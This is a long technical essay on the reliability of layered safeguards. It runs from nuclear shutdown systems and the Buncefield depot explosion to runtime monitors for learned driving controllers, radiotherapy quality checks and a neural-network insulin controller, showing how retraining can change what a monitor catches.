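Littlewood and Rushby found one arrangement in which probabilities can be multiplied again. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of software. Nobody could credibly claim that so much code was free of faults, so this system was required to have a PFD no worse than 0.001. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, and an engineer might reasonably claim that such a design contains no dangerous fault.

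Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Littlewood and Rushby call B perfect if no design fault will ever stop it from acting on a demand, however long it runs. Nobody can be certain of that, so they give B a probability of being imperfect. The argument then goes as follows:

1. If B is perfect, the reactor shuts down on every demand, whatever A does.
2. If B is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A fails.
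3. The pair can then fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
4. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. A failure of A on a particular demand therefore does not make it any more likely.

The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

chance that both systems fail on a demand ≤ PFD of A × probability that B is imperfect

Hard demands no longer invalidate the calculation, because step 2 already assumes that an imperfect B fails on every hard demand. The drawback is that an imperfect B gets no credit, even if it would have worked most of the time.

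Assessors don't know either number exactly, and their doubts about the two can be connected. If A fails in a test, they may wonder whether the engineers misunderstood the hazard, in which case B could be wrong too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a separate term for faults common to both systems. If this term is 0.00001, the PFD of A is 0.001 and the probability that B is imperfect is 0.01, the bound is 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01, or one failure in 50,000 demands. If better engineering reduced the figures for A and B to 0.0001 each, their product would fall to one in 100 million, but the total would still be about one in 100,000 because of the common faults.

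The argument has demanding conditions. Each system must be able to make the plant safe by itself, and the two must share almost no equipment. The tests of A must present demands in the same proportions as real operation. If B ever fails a test because of its design, the claim that it is perfect no longer holds and the engineers have to replace B. In 2012 nobody had experience of estimating a probability of imperfection, so the 0.01 was a deliberately cautious judgement.

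A second shutdown system adds another source of unnecessary shutdowns. Littlewood and Rushby include these in the overall risk, since a false trip costs money and can sometimes be dangerous. Measures to avoid false alarms can also suppress real warnings. In February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because their fuel tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. A separate device was monitoring the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer was designed to disregard its low-fuel signal unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them could no longer send commands to the pumps but was still classed as healthy.

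A second neural network would be a poor choice for B, because nobody could show that it was free of dangerous faults. The float switch is a much better candidate. But Littlewood and Rushby set aside hardware failures to concentrate on design, so their analysis doesn't cover the chance that a perfectly designed float seizes.

### The missing padlock at Buncefield

The petrol tank that overflowed at the Buncefield depot in December 2005 had a high-level switch meant to work independently of the gauge. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the gauge stopped registering the rising fuel at 3.05 in the morning. The switch should have closed the pipeline valves when the petrol got too high, but it did nothing. By 5.37, petrol was spilling from the roof vents. More than 250,000 litres had escaped when the vapour exploded just after 6.01, injuring more than 40 people.

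When the tank's floating lid rose far enough, it was supposed to lift a weight and trigger the switch. A lever on the outside let a technician test the switch without filling the tank. Raising the lever triggered the switch, and returning the lever to horizontal put the switch back in service. But the manufacturer sold the same switch for detecting low fuel levels, so the lever could also go down, and in a high-level installation that position disabled the switch. A padlock was meant to hold the lever horizontal. The contractor's staff apparently thought the padlock was only for preventing tampering, and installed the switch without it. After tests, they left the lever either in the disabled position or free to fall into it.

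Everyone involved knew the switch was a safety device. The padlock was a hidden safeguard because the people who handled it thought it had another purpose.

The gauge had also stuck 14 times in little more than three months, a rate of about 50 times a year. An analyst who used the invented tank's figures, one fault every ten years and a trip that failed one time in 100, would have underestimated the fault rate by a factor of about 500. The estimate for the trip would have been 100 times too low, because a disabled switch has a PFD of 1. Most of the gauge faults did not lead to a spill, because staff noticed and freed the gauge or called the contractor. But the unreliable gauge made the depot more dependent on the switch, which was often disabled, and managers never looked at the two problems together.

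There was also little time to act. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge, which had the same effect as fitting a bigger pump. The bunds then leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through the walls, and fuel and firefighting foam reached the groundwater.

### How proof tests keep a PFD low

A *proof test* deliberately tries the safeguard at fixed intervals to find faults, such as a seized float or a lowered lever, before the safeguard is next needed. The interval between tests largely determines the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

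Suppose a float switch seizes once in 50 years on average, and a technician tests it every year and repairs it if necessary. A failure can happen at any time between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half a year. Half a year in every 50 is 1 percent of the time, which gives a PFD of about 0.01. If the technician tests the switch only every five years, the average failure goes unnoticed for two and a half years and the PFD rises to about 0.05. The invented tank would then overflow five times as often, even with the same equipment.

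This arithmetic assumes that the test exercises the whole safeguard and leaves it working. The Buncefield lever triggered the alarm circuit without the lid having to lift the weight, so the switch could pass even if a rising lid would not have set it off. The test could also leave the switch disabled. If one test in 100 leaves a switch disabled until the next test, that adds about 0.01 to its PFD, however often it is tested. A second person can check the lever after each test, but changing the design is more reliable. After the explosion, the manufacturer added a pin that stops the lever from going below horizontal.

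### When the numbers are guesses

A company with good test records can estimate the PFD of a float switch reasonably well. It usually has much less evidence about how often an operator will miss an alarm or what share of failures two switches have in common, so an expert estimates these figures. Errors in the estimates multiply too. If each of the four numbers for the tank could be three times too high or too low, the true frequency could be anywhere from one overflow in about 1,200 years to one in about 8 million years.

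Errors in these estimates affect comparisons between designs less than they affect total overflow frequencies. If the layers are independent, removing a trip with a PFD of 0.01 makes overflows 100 times more frequent, whether the operator misses one alarm in ten or one in three. That factor is only as accurate as the 0.01, so an owner who wants to know whether the trip matters should test the trip before refining the other estimates.

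Testing cannot confirm very small failure probabilities. Littlewood and Rushby consider random testing feasible for a PFD down to about 0.0001. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They add that running several versions doesn't solve the problem, because no experiment can confirm that the versions fail independently at such low failure rates either. The one-in-100-billion figure in the Therac-25 safety analysis was far smaller than any probability AECL could have confirmed by testing.

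British assessors commonly deal with this by setting a *claim limit*, the lowest failure probability they will accept for any system, however good the calculation looks. Littlewood and Rushby put it at around 0.0001 or 0.00001. The limit allows for doubts that no individual PFD covers, such as a hazard nobody thought of. It also prevents a designer from making up for a missing safeguard on paper by entering ever smaller PFDs for the remaining ones.

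Even a good measurement of the switch's probability of failure on demand (PFD) was made while the old controller filled the tank, and a learned controller may cause overflows that the switch is slower to catch.

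## Do old safeguards still catch the errors of a learned controller?

A float switch can work perfectly and still not prevent a spill. Suppose the learned controller can open a valve from a tank uphill as well as run the pump. If it opens the valve at the wrong moment, the float rises and the switch cuts power to the pump, but fuel keeps flowing in by gravity. The switch is as reliable as before, but its coverage, the share of the controller's dangerous errors that it catches, has fallen.

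### Why a monitor's test results do not carry over

Crashes of a good self-driving car are so rare that its developers can't easily measure the crash rate on the road. A safety monitor seems to offer a shortcut, which Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, describe before rejecting it. Call a situation a hazard if the car would crash unless something intervened. Then:

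crashes per kilometre = hazards per kilometre × (1 − coverage)

If the controller creates one hazard every 10,000 kilometres and the monitor catches 99 percent of them, the car crashes once every million kilometres. To confirm that rate directly with 95 percent confidence, the developers would have to drive about 3 million kilometres without a crash. Measuring the hazard rate and the catch rate separately seems to require much less driving. About 100,000 kilometres would give a rough hazard rate, and a simulator could supply hundreds of hazards for testing the monitor. After retraining the controller, the developers would only have to remeasure the hazard rate.

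The equation is correct, but coverage isn't a property of the monitor alone. It also depends on which errors the controller makes. Suppose a monitor catches every obstacle straight ahead but only half of the cyclists who cross from the side, and retraining changes the hazards that the controller creates over some fixed distance:

| Controller | Obstacles ahead | Crossing cyclists | Coverage | Expected crashes |
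|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 8 | 2 | 90% | 1 |
| After retraining | 2 | 3 | 70% | 1.5 |

The new controller creates half as many hazards, but the car crashes more often because the safeguard catches a smaller share of them. Anyone who assumed that share was unchanged would have predicted half as many crashes as before.

Coverage can fall without the car becoming more dangerous. If the retrained controller had created two hazards of each kind, coverage would have dropped to 75 percent, but the expected number of crashes would have stayed at one. The car becomes more dangerous only if some hazards that the monitor handles badly become more frequent. Developers can't tell whether that has happened from coverage alone, so they also need the crash rate of the controller and monitor together.

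### A simulated car that improved and crashed more

To test whether this could happen in practice, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli trained a neural network to drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and saved it at five stages of training. The monitor used no machine learning. It had its own lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and triggered emergency braking when the car was going too fast for its distance from an object ahead.

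Each version of the network attempted the same 2,400 trips, which combined 150 routes with four levels of traffic and four random variations. A trip without the monitor ended at the destination or at the first crash. To test the monitor fairly, the researchers recorded the network's commands, replayed them, and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before each crash. If the monitor had been on for the whole trip, an early false alarm could have slowed the car so that it never met the same hazard.

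Averaged over the four traffic levels, the results were:

| Training stage | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 73% | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 75% | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 70% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 70% | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 58% | 0.17 |

Between stages 2 and 5, crashes fell by 31 percent with the network alone but rose by 13 percent with the monitor added. Crashes with the monitor rose at every traffic level, by 4 to 18 percent. Reusing the coverage measured at stage 2 would have underestimated the monitored car's crash rate at stage 5 by 39 percent.

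Coverage barely changed from stage 1 to stage 2, however, and the monitored car got the full benefit of the better controller. The monitor also made all five versions safer, so the results don't support removing it.

The simulated car was crude and, even at its best, crashed every two or three kilometres without the monitor. The five versions came from one training run, so nobody can tell from them how often retraining has this effect. Braking could only help in this experiment, whereas on a real road a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. The monitor raised a false alarm in 0.4 to 1 percent of time steps. At ten steps a second, that is one every 10 to 25 seconds on average, although the count includes alerts that were merely early. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can occur and make no claim about how common it is in real cars.

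Nobody seems to have published a replication. Strigini and other colleagues have since studied the related question of how far a vehicle's safe record before a change can count as evidence after it. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) cites three of their papers on it.

### A switching rule that does not depend on the controller

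The lidar monitor caught some errors and missed others, so its success rate depended on which errors occurred. The *Simplex architecture* aims for a monitor that stops every unsafe command, as long as certain conditions hold. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, presented it as a way to upgrade control software safely even if the new modules contain errors. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998), in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, applied it to a process for making computer chips. The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement, with a secondary flight controller based on the control laws of the older 747.

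Simplex pairs an advanced controller, which nobody has proved safe, with a simple one that somebody has. On a car, it repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A switching rule works out where the car will be at the next check if it follows the command.
3. If the simple controller could still stop the car safely from there, the command goes through.
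4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and brakes.

Yang, Islam and colleagues call the set of states from which the simple controller is guaranteed to recover the *recoverable region*. The rule has to act before the car leaves this region, and that may be well before anything looks wrong.

Take a car with a top speed of 50 kilometres an hour, or 13.9 metres a second, approaching a parked lorry. Suppose the rule runs ten times a second, the brakes take half a second to respond, and they then reduce the speed by 7 metres a second every second. The car needs:

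- 13.9 × 0.1 = 1.4 metres until the next check
- 13.9 × 0.5 = 6.9 metres until the brakes respond
- 13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 13.8 metres to stop

The simple controller must therefore take over if the lorry is less than 22.1 metres away. The calculation assumes the worst command the advanced controller could give, which is to keep going at top speed, so the distance stays the same however that controller is trained or retrained and whatever kinds of mistakes it makes.

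Some designs take advantage of this by retraining the controller while it is in use. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) describes a system that retrains its neural network after the simple controller takes over and can then return control to the network. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) tested a related design and found that retraining made the network safer and slightly improved its performance.

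The guarantee depends on the physical assumptions. On a wet road, where the same brakes might slow the car by only 4 metres per second each second, a car that followed the 22.1-metre rule could hit the lorry at about 33 kilometres an hour. The sensor's range also matters. If the lidar reliably detects objects only within 15 metres, the car has to stay below about 39 kilometres an hour. Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, point out that existing methods for designing the backup controller don't set a deadline for recovery, so the backup may recover too late to help.

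The advanced controller's training can matter again here. A new version that drives faster in the rain will break the assumption about the brakes more often, even though the proof hasn't changed.

### Letting the safety layer use learned outputs

A rule this cautious stops the car too often. In an earlier design called Perception Simplex, a conventional lidar program looks for obstacles that the neural network has missed. The program is proven to detect any object above a minimum height, which depends on the object's distance. But it can't recognise lanes, so it may trigger an emergency stop for a car parked safely in the next lane.

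*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets information flow both ways between the safety layer and the learned system. When the safety layer rejects a command, it sends the learned system the positions of the obstacles and requests a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the safety layer brakes. The safety layer also uses lane boundaries from the learned system to choose its response to an obstacle. It brakes for one in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away.

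Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer from relying on unverified learned outputs. Bansal and colleagues argue that the layer may use such an output if it neither feeds into the guarded function nor depends on that function. When the guarded function is obstacle detection, they allow the layer to use lane detection, which neither feeds into the obstacle detector nor uses its results. They rule out a program that prepares images for the obstacle detector, because an error in that program could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer.

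Their guarantee is that a missed obstacle will not cause a crash, provided that:

- the safety layer's checks are correct and a safe action is always available
- the sensors and brakes work
- obstacles are stationary or moving away
- the lane boundaries are right

The last condition is the most debatable. Bansal and colleagues compare it to assuming that the brakes work, since an error about the car's lane is dangerous anyway. But the older design would still brake for a lorry that the network had missed, even if the network had also got the lanes wrong. In the new design, a lane error could make the system register the lorry as being in the next lane, and the car would then only release the accelerator.

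Their formulas show how much this could raise the risk of a crash when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail. Suppose the lane error alone causes a crash 20 percent of the time, the missed obstacle would cause one 90 percent of the time without a safety layer, and the lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. With these invented figures, the chance of a crash is 20 percent in the older design, 56 percent in the new one and 92 percent with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the risk "marginally higher", but the size of the increase depends on how often lane errors mislead the safety layer and how often the two failures coincide. In their test car, both outputs came from one learned model that used the same camera and lidar, so a common-cause failure is plausible.

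The two directions of communication were tested in separate simulators. In the first, the network alone crashed in all ten runs with an undetected obstacle in the car's own lane, while both safety designs stopped the car every time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, there were no crashes, but the older design completed one run in ten and the new design completed seven. In the second simulator, a planner that received the obstacle positions finished 29 of 39 runs without an emergency stop. The new design reduces unnecessary braking, but the tests assumed correct lane detection throughout, so they did not cover the failure that the new link makes possible.

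### What a monitor catches and what it costs

A monitor could achieve perfect coverage by never letting the car move, so *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures to use together. *Safety gain* is the danger that the monitor removes. *Residual hazard* is the danger that remains, compared with a system whose model makes no mistakes. *Availability cost* is the useful work that the system loses because of the monitor.

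For a model that interprets images one at a time, each measure can be a share of all the images:

- safety gain: the model is wrong and the monitor rejects its answer
- residual hazard: the model is wrong and the monitor accepts its answer
- availability cost: the model is right and the monitor rejects its answer

The first two add up to the model's error rate, and coverage is the safety gain divided by that sum.

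*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) applies these measures to a small neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in its training data. By the paper's strict standard for locating the runway, the network was wrong on 20.2 percent of the images.

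The researchers tried three monitors. The first checks the aircraft's position and angle against the approach the system was designed for. The second compares the image's brightness, colour saturation and two other properties with those of the training images. The third checks values inside the network and rejects an answer if they fall outside the range seen in correct detections. The last column of the table follows from the other three columns.

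| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught 48 percent of the errors but rejected 41 percent of all the images. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught about 41 percent of the errors. Nearly 18 percent of the answers that passed all three monitors were still wrong. Dario and colleagues conclude that availability is still too low for safety-critical use.

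They also degraded the images with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. The monitor of internal values caught 34 percent of the network's errors on the brightest images but only 6 percent on the noisiest. The network and the monitor were the same in both tests, so the share of errors a monitor catches can change with the conditions even without retraining. The monitor of image properties caught every error on the noisiest images, but only because it rejected every image.

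Scores for single images can also be a poor guide to how a monitor affects the whole system. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor on a simulated car that had to brake for a pedestrian. The monitor caught about three quarters of the errors in individual images and reduced availability by 6.5 percent. Over full runs, however, it prevented only half of the accidents, and availability fell by 80 percent because a single false alarm stopped the car and ended the run.

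Rejecting an answer can also be unsafe. In the same paper, a drone looking for an emergency landing site opened its parachute on the spot if the monitor rejected every candidate. A monitor that rejected a good site could therefore make the landing more dangerous.

### What to retest after each retraining

If the plant, the sensors and the brakes have not changed, some earlier evidence remains valid. How much depends on the type of safeguard:

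| Safeguard | Evidence that remains valid | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Separate monitor, such as a lidar brake | Hardware reliability and detection range | Coverage of the new version's own errors, and false alarms |
| Simplex switching rule | Proof of the recoverable region | Whether the new version stays within the proof's assumptions, and how often the rule takes over |
| Safety layer that uses a learned output | Tests of the parts that use only their own sensors | The learned output, including cases where it and the guarded function fail together |
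| Monitor that compares inputs with the training data | Its thresholds, if the training data are the same | Coverage and false alarms |
| Monitor that reads the model's internal values | None, because retraining changes the values | Everything, after refitting the monitor to the new version |

The replay method of Terrosi and colleagues is a practical way to start testing a separate monitor. Developers run the new version of the controller on a fixed set of scenarios, record the situations in which it would crash, and test the monitor on those. The situations must come from the new version because it may no longer create the hazards recorded from the old one.

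Measuring the monitor's coverage gets harder as the controller improves, because there are fewer hazards to test it on. If the new version creates only 20 hazards and the monitor catches them all, the developers can be 95 percent confident only that coverage is above 86 percent. To show 99 percent, they would need about 300 hazards without a miss. At one hazard every 10,000 kilometres, collecting 300 on the road would take 3 million kilometres, the distance the shortcut was supposed to save. A simulator can produce hazards much faster, but the result is reliable only if they resemble those the new version creates on the road.

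## Medicine: which checks have been shown to catch dangerous errors?

Measuring how many errors a safeguard catches requires known errors, and a self-driving car that rarely crashes provides few. Radiotherapy clinics provide more, because their staff report mistakes that did no harm and auditors send them dummy patients with dose meters inside. Trained models now also outline organs and plan doses, so the old checks now have to catch errors that nobody anticipated when clinics adopted those checks.

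### From the scan to the beam

Radiotherapy starts with a CT scan. A person or a program outlines the tumour and the nearby organs on each slice. A doctor prescribes the dose, and the clinic adds a margin around the tumour because organs move and patients' positions vary between sessions. A planning system works out how the machine should aim and shape its beams. In intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT), the strength varies across each beam, so nobody can confirm the dose by looking at the settings.

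| Step | What can go wrong | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Outlining | Part of the tumour is left out | Review of the outlines, slice by slice |
| Prescription and margin | Wrong dose, or a margin that is too small | Plan reviews by a doctor and a medical physicist, limits on the entry form |
| Dose calculation | The planning system has a wrong model of the beam | Independent recalculation, measurement before treatment |
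| Transfer to the machine | A file is incomplete | Measurement before treatment, checklists |
| Each treatment session | The patient is in the wrong position, or the machine delivers the wrong dose | A pause by the therapists before the beam, X-ray images, distance to the skin, dose measured behind the patient, weekly chart check |

Interlocks inside the machine, of the kind the Therac-25 lacked, come after all of these. They stop the beam if the machine is in a dangerous state, but they don't catch a bad treatment plan, because a machine that delivers one correctly is working normally.

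### Fifteen checks and 4,407 incidents

*Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (Ford et al., 2012) drew on 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics reported between 2007 and 2010. None had harmed a patient. The researchers selected the 292 that could have been severe and a random sample of 30 minor ones, then judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each.

The physicist's review of the finished plan could have caught 63 percent of the errors, and no other single check could have caught half. Seven checks together could have caught 97 percent, which would have cut the share missed from 37 percent to 3 percent. Adding more checks brought no improvement. The most effective combination mixed reviews of the plan with checks at the treatment machine, such as X-ray images and the dose measured behind the patient. Ford said in Health Imaging's *AAPM*, a news report on the study,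 that clinicians "may not have appreciated how effective they are in combination".

Many clinics run each IMRT plan on the machine before treatment, with detectors in place of the patient. In these data, this measurement added little to what the other checks could detect.

The 97 percent is closer to an upper limit than to a measured catch rate, because Ford and colleagues counted the errors each check could have detected, and a physicist can miss a visible mistake. The incident files also contain only errors that somebody noticed, so they would rarely include an error that was invisible to every check. The true share that gets through may well be above 3 percent.

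### Recalculating the dose against measuring it

A physical test avoids both problems, because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the error. The Imaging and Radiation Oncology Core (IROC), which audits American clinics that take part in clinical trials, has clinics plan and deliver a treatment to a plastic head and neck. Dose meters inside it record the dose delivered. The clinics also submit the results of their own pre-treatment measurements.

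IROC separately recalculated the doses from the clinics' plan files with a commercial program, Mobius3D. *Independent recalculation outperforms traditional measurement-based IMRT QA methods in detecting unacceptable plans* (Kry, 2018) compared these recalculations with the clinics' measurements. Of 337 irradiations, 18 failed the audit. The clinics' measurements had flagged one of the 18 (6 percent), and the recalculation flagged 13 (72 percent).

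With only eighteen failures, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, from about 47 to 90 percent for the recalculation and from almost zero to 27 percent for the measurements, but they do not overlap. The recalculation also raised more false alarms, so Kry compared the methods across all possible alarm thresholds. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the recalculation scored 0.79 and the measurements 0.60. Neither method was good at finding smaller errors.

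*A six‐year review of more than 13,000 patient‐specific IMRT QA results* found that 2.3 percent of plans failed the pre-treatment measurement. The clinic used two methods, one that measured the dose at a single point and one that compared a map of measured doses with the plan. With the criteria the clinic had chosen, the map comparison detected few plan errors. The review warns that a clinic where no plan ever fails may have a test that cannot detect plan errors. Similarly, an empty log for a float switch doesn't show whether the switch works.

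How much protection a recalculation adds depends on where its beam data come from. *Commissioning* means setting up such a program for a particular clinic. *Commissioning of the Mobius3D independent dose verification system for TomoTherapy* explains that the planning system and traditional recalculations generally need the same set of measurements. If a physicist measured the beam wrongly, both will be wrong in the same way and will agree. Mobius3D instead comes with beam models based on IROC's data from hundreds of machines, according to *Comprehensive Patient-Specific Intensity-Modulated Radiation Therapy Quality Assurance Comparing Mobius3D/FX to Conventional Methods*.

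During commissioning, however, the clinic compares those models with its own planning system and can adjust them. A physicist who adjusts the checker until it matches the planning system may copy that system's error into it. IROC's comparison used generic models for each class of machine, so the 72 percent applies to a checker that nobody had tuned to the clinic.

Recalculation also misses some errors. It takes the scan, the outlines and the prescription from the plan, so an accurate calculation for the wrong target will pass. It also doesn't involve running the machine. *Evaluation of the efficiency and effectiveness of independent dose calculation* considers pairing it with an analysis of the machine's log files as an alternative to measurement. But the machine records those logs itself, so an inaccurate position sensor can cause errors in both the delivery and the log.

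### When a model draws the outlines

Outlining is among the most mature uses of machine learning in radiotherapy. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026) reports that it saves considerable time and makes outlines more consistent, but that models may fail on unusual anatomy and poor images. None of the checks on dose calculation can catch an outlining error. If the model leaves out part of a tumour, the planning system will treat that part as tissue to spare, the recalculation will match the planned dose, and the machine will deliver that dose.

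The main check is still human review. According to *AI in Proton Therapy Treatment Planning* (2026), checking outlines depends heavily on doctors and dosimetrists, the specialists who prepare treatment plans, and they need to evaluate automated outlines slice by slice. A small deviation next to the spinal cord can matter more than a large one elsewhere, so a good geometrical match is not enough. Clinics also lack agreed standards for which outlines to accept, according to *Evaluation and failure analysis of four commercial deep learning‐based autosegmentation software* (2025).

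Updating the model raises the same difficulty as retraining a driving network. *Real‐world clinical impact of implementing and updating a deep learning‐based automatic contouring* (2026) followed a rectal cancer contouring system through an update in routine use. Its average overlap score, which is 1 when the automated and reference outlines coincide, improved from 0.88 to 0.93, but that average doesn't show whether a clinic's reviewers will spot the remaining errors.

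Developers are building automated checkers for these outlines, some of which use machine learning. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-based multi-organ contour quality assurance with uncertainty estimation* (2026) presents an AI checker that estimates its own uncertainty. *A dual-layer quality assurance approach leveraging dose prediction for efficient review* (2025) uses predicted doses to make the review of brain outlines more efficient. Either could save reviewers time. But low-contrast images are hard for outlining models, and a checker that uses the same images may make errors in the same places.

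Some clinics now use online adaptive radiotherapy, in which they make a new plan while the patient lies on the table. This leaves no time to test the plan on a dummy first, so clinics skip that measurement whether or not anyone has decided they can do without it. *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system* (2025) notes that clinics have to re-evaluate their checks when they introduce such technology, and that radiotherapy errors come more often from the workflow than from equipment or software.

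### Five physicists and a wrong margin

The Radiation Planning Assistant, intended for clinics in low- and middle-income countries, automates most of the workflow. In a prototype that clinics do not yet use, staff fill in a form with the targets, dose and margins and upload a scan, and the program does the outlining and planning.

*Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a physicist would notice a wrong entry. The team produced plans for 20 prostate patients, five of them with a deliberately wrong dose, margin or both. Five physicists at one institution reviewed the plans in their usual way, with access to the clinic's standard doses and margins but not to the form.

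The physicists caught about 80 percent of the wrong doses and never questioned a correct one. The exact share is uncertain because the paper reports three wrong prescriptions in its text but two in its table.

The physicists did much worse at checking margins. The standard margin around the prostate was 4 to 6 millimetres, but the researchers had entered 3 millimetres for four patients. Two of the five physicists did not check margins at all and missed all four errors. The other three each found all four, but they also objected to 14, 11 and 6 of the 16 plans with correct margins. Only 12 of their 43 objections were right, and a clinic with that many false alarms would have trouble taking later objections seriously.

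The bad plans met all their dose targets because the software evaluated them using the incorrect margin on the form. With the correct margin, the median value for the minimum dose to 98 percent of the prostate target fell from 59.0 gray to 56.2, below the required 57. Recalculation and measurement would also have missed the error, since both start from the plan as entered.

Court and colleagues tried two aids. Adding "NonStandardMargin" to the labels of the affected structures made no difference. They then added a reference outline, drawn by another program 5 millimetres outside the target, and specificity did not improve. Different programs expand an outline slightly differently, so a physicist who redraws the margin to check it can mistake that difference for an error. The form also had fixed limits. Such limits can block an absurd margin but still allow a plausible wrong one, and 3 millimetres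 was within the permitted range.

The developers are now adding each clinic's standard margins as defaults, and a warning when someone changes them. Neither change has test results yet. The study was small, and people, not the model, made the errors. It is still a useful correction to the 2012 figures, in which the physicist's review was the strongest single check. In this study, two out of five physicists did not perform the part of that review relevant to one dangerous error.

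### A neural network doses insulin

A radiotherapy clinic usually has days to check a plan, but an insulin controller for type 1 diabetes makes a dosing decision every five minutes, often while the patient is asleep.

The University of Virginia's controller reads a glucose sensor, predicts the patient's future glucose levels, and searches for the series of doses that would best bring them to the target. It gives the first dose, then repeats the process. This method, *model predictive control*, needs a lot of computing for a device as small as a pump. In *Neural Networks for on-chip Model Predictive Control*, Castillo, Pryor and colleagues (2025) trained a network to produce nearly the same dose in a single pass.

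The researchers ran the original controller on 100 virtual patients for a total of 4.5 million simulated days, which gave about 1.3 billion examples. Most were ordinary moments that differed very little. A network trained on all of them would do best in common states and worst in rare ones, so the researchers removed near-duplicates and kept more examples where a small change in the patient's state changes the dose sharply. This made the network about four times as accurate.

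The trial compared the network with the algorithm it imitated. Fifteen adults spent 18 hours on each, in random order, in a supervised hotel with the same meals and activities. Their glucose was in the target range 86 percent of the time with the network and 87 percent with the original algorithm. It was too low 2.0 percent of the time with the network and 1.8 percent with the original. When both programs received identical inputs, their recommendations differed by an average of 0.031 units an hour. No serious adverse events occurred.

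The trial makes it unlikely that the network was drastically worse than the original in ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about rare overdoses. The University of Virginia's registry record, *Neural-net Artificial Pancreas (NAP)*, states that the study was too small to test formally whether the network was as good. The network controlled insulin for only about 11 days in total. None of the 15 people had a serious event, but the true risk per session could still be as high as 18 percent.

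A later version is small enough to run on existing pump hardware. In *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), six adults used it for a week of normal life, again without a serious event. The review *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026) reports that 99 percent of its small automatic doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's. If it issues a command every five minutes, the other 1 percent is about three doses a day. The later version never deviated from the original when glucose was below 70 milligrams per decilitre, where extra insulin is most dangerous.

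The original controller searches only for doses that keep total delivery between 0 and 1 unit a minute and change it by at most 0.05 units a minute from one step to the next, so it cannot return a dose outside those limits. The network learned from examples within those limits, and its training score measured how closely its doses matched the original controller's. That score does not rule out a dose outside the limits. Castillo and colleagues describe a mathematical step that can move a network's answer back inside such limits, but they do not say whether a separate limiter checked the doses in the trials.

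Imitation is also an easy case, because engineers can run the original program and its imitation on any input and look for disagreements. A controller that develops its own strategy has no original for comparison. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) therefore adds two safety layers to such a controller. A learned forecaster corrects proposals it predicts to be unsafe, and fixed rules enforce hard limits. *GlucOS* (2024) pairs a learned meal predictor with a simple formula that uses only sensor readings and the insulin already delivered.

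The formula still depends on the glucose sensor, so it gives little protection if that sensor reads too high. A cap on hourly insulin would still work, as long as it ran separately from the controller and kept its own count of the insulin delivered.

### What the device rules require

American and European rules require manufacturers to control these risks but mostly let them choose how. In the United States, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 amendment to the law, it can also get the FDA's agreement to planned changes in advance. Under the agency's guidance on AI devices, such a plan describes the changes, the tests each new version must pass and the effect on risk. A retrained model that stays within the plan needs no new application. To follow the guidance, a manufacturer has to provide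 evidence about the new version but does not have to add an independent safeguard around it.

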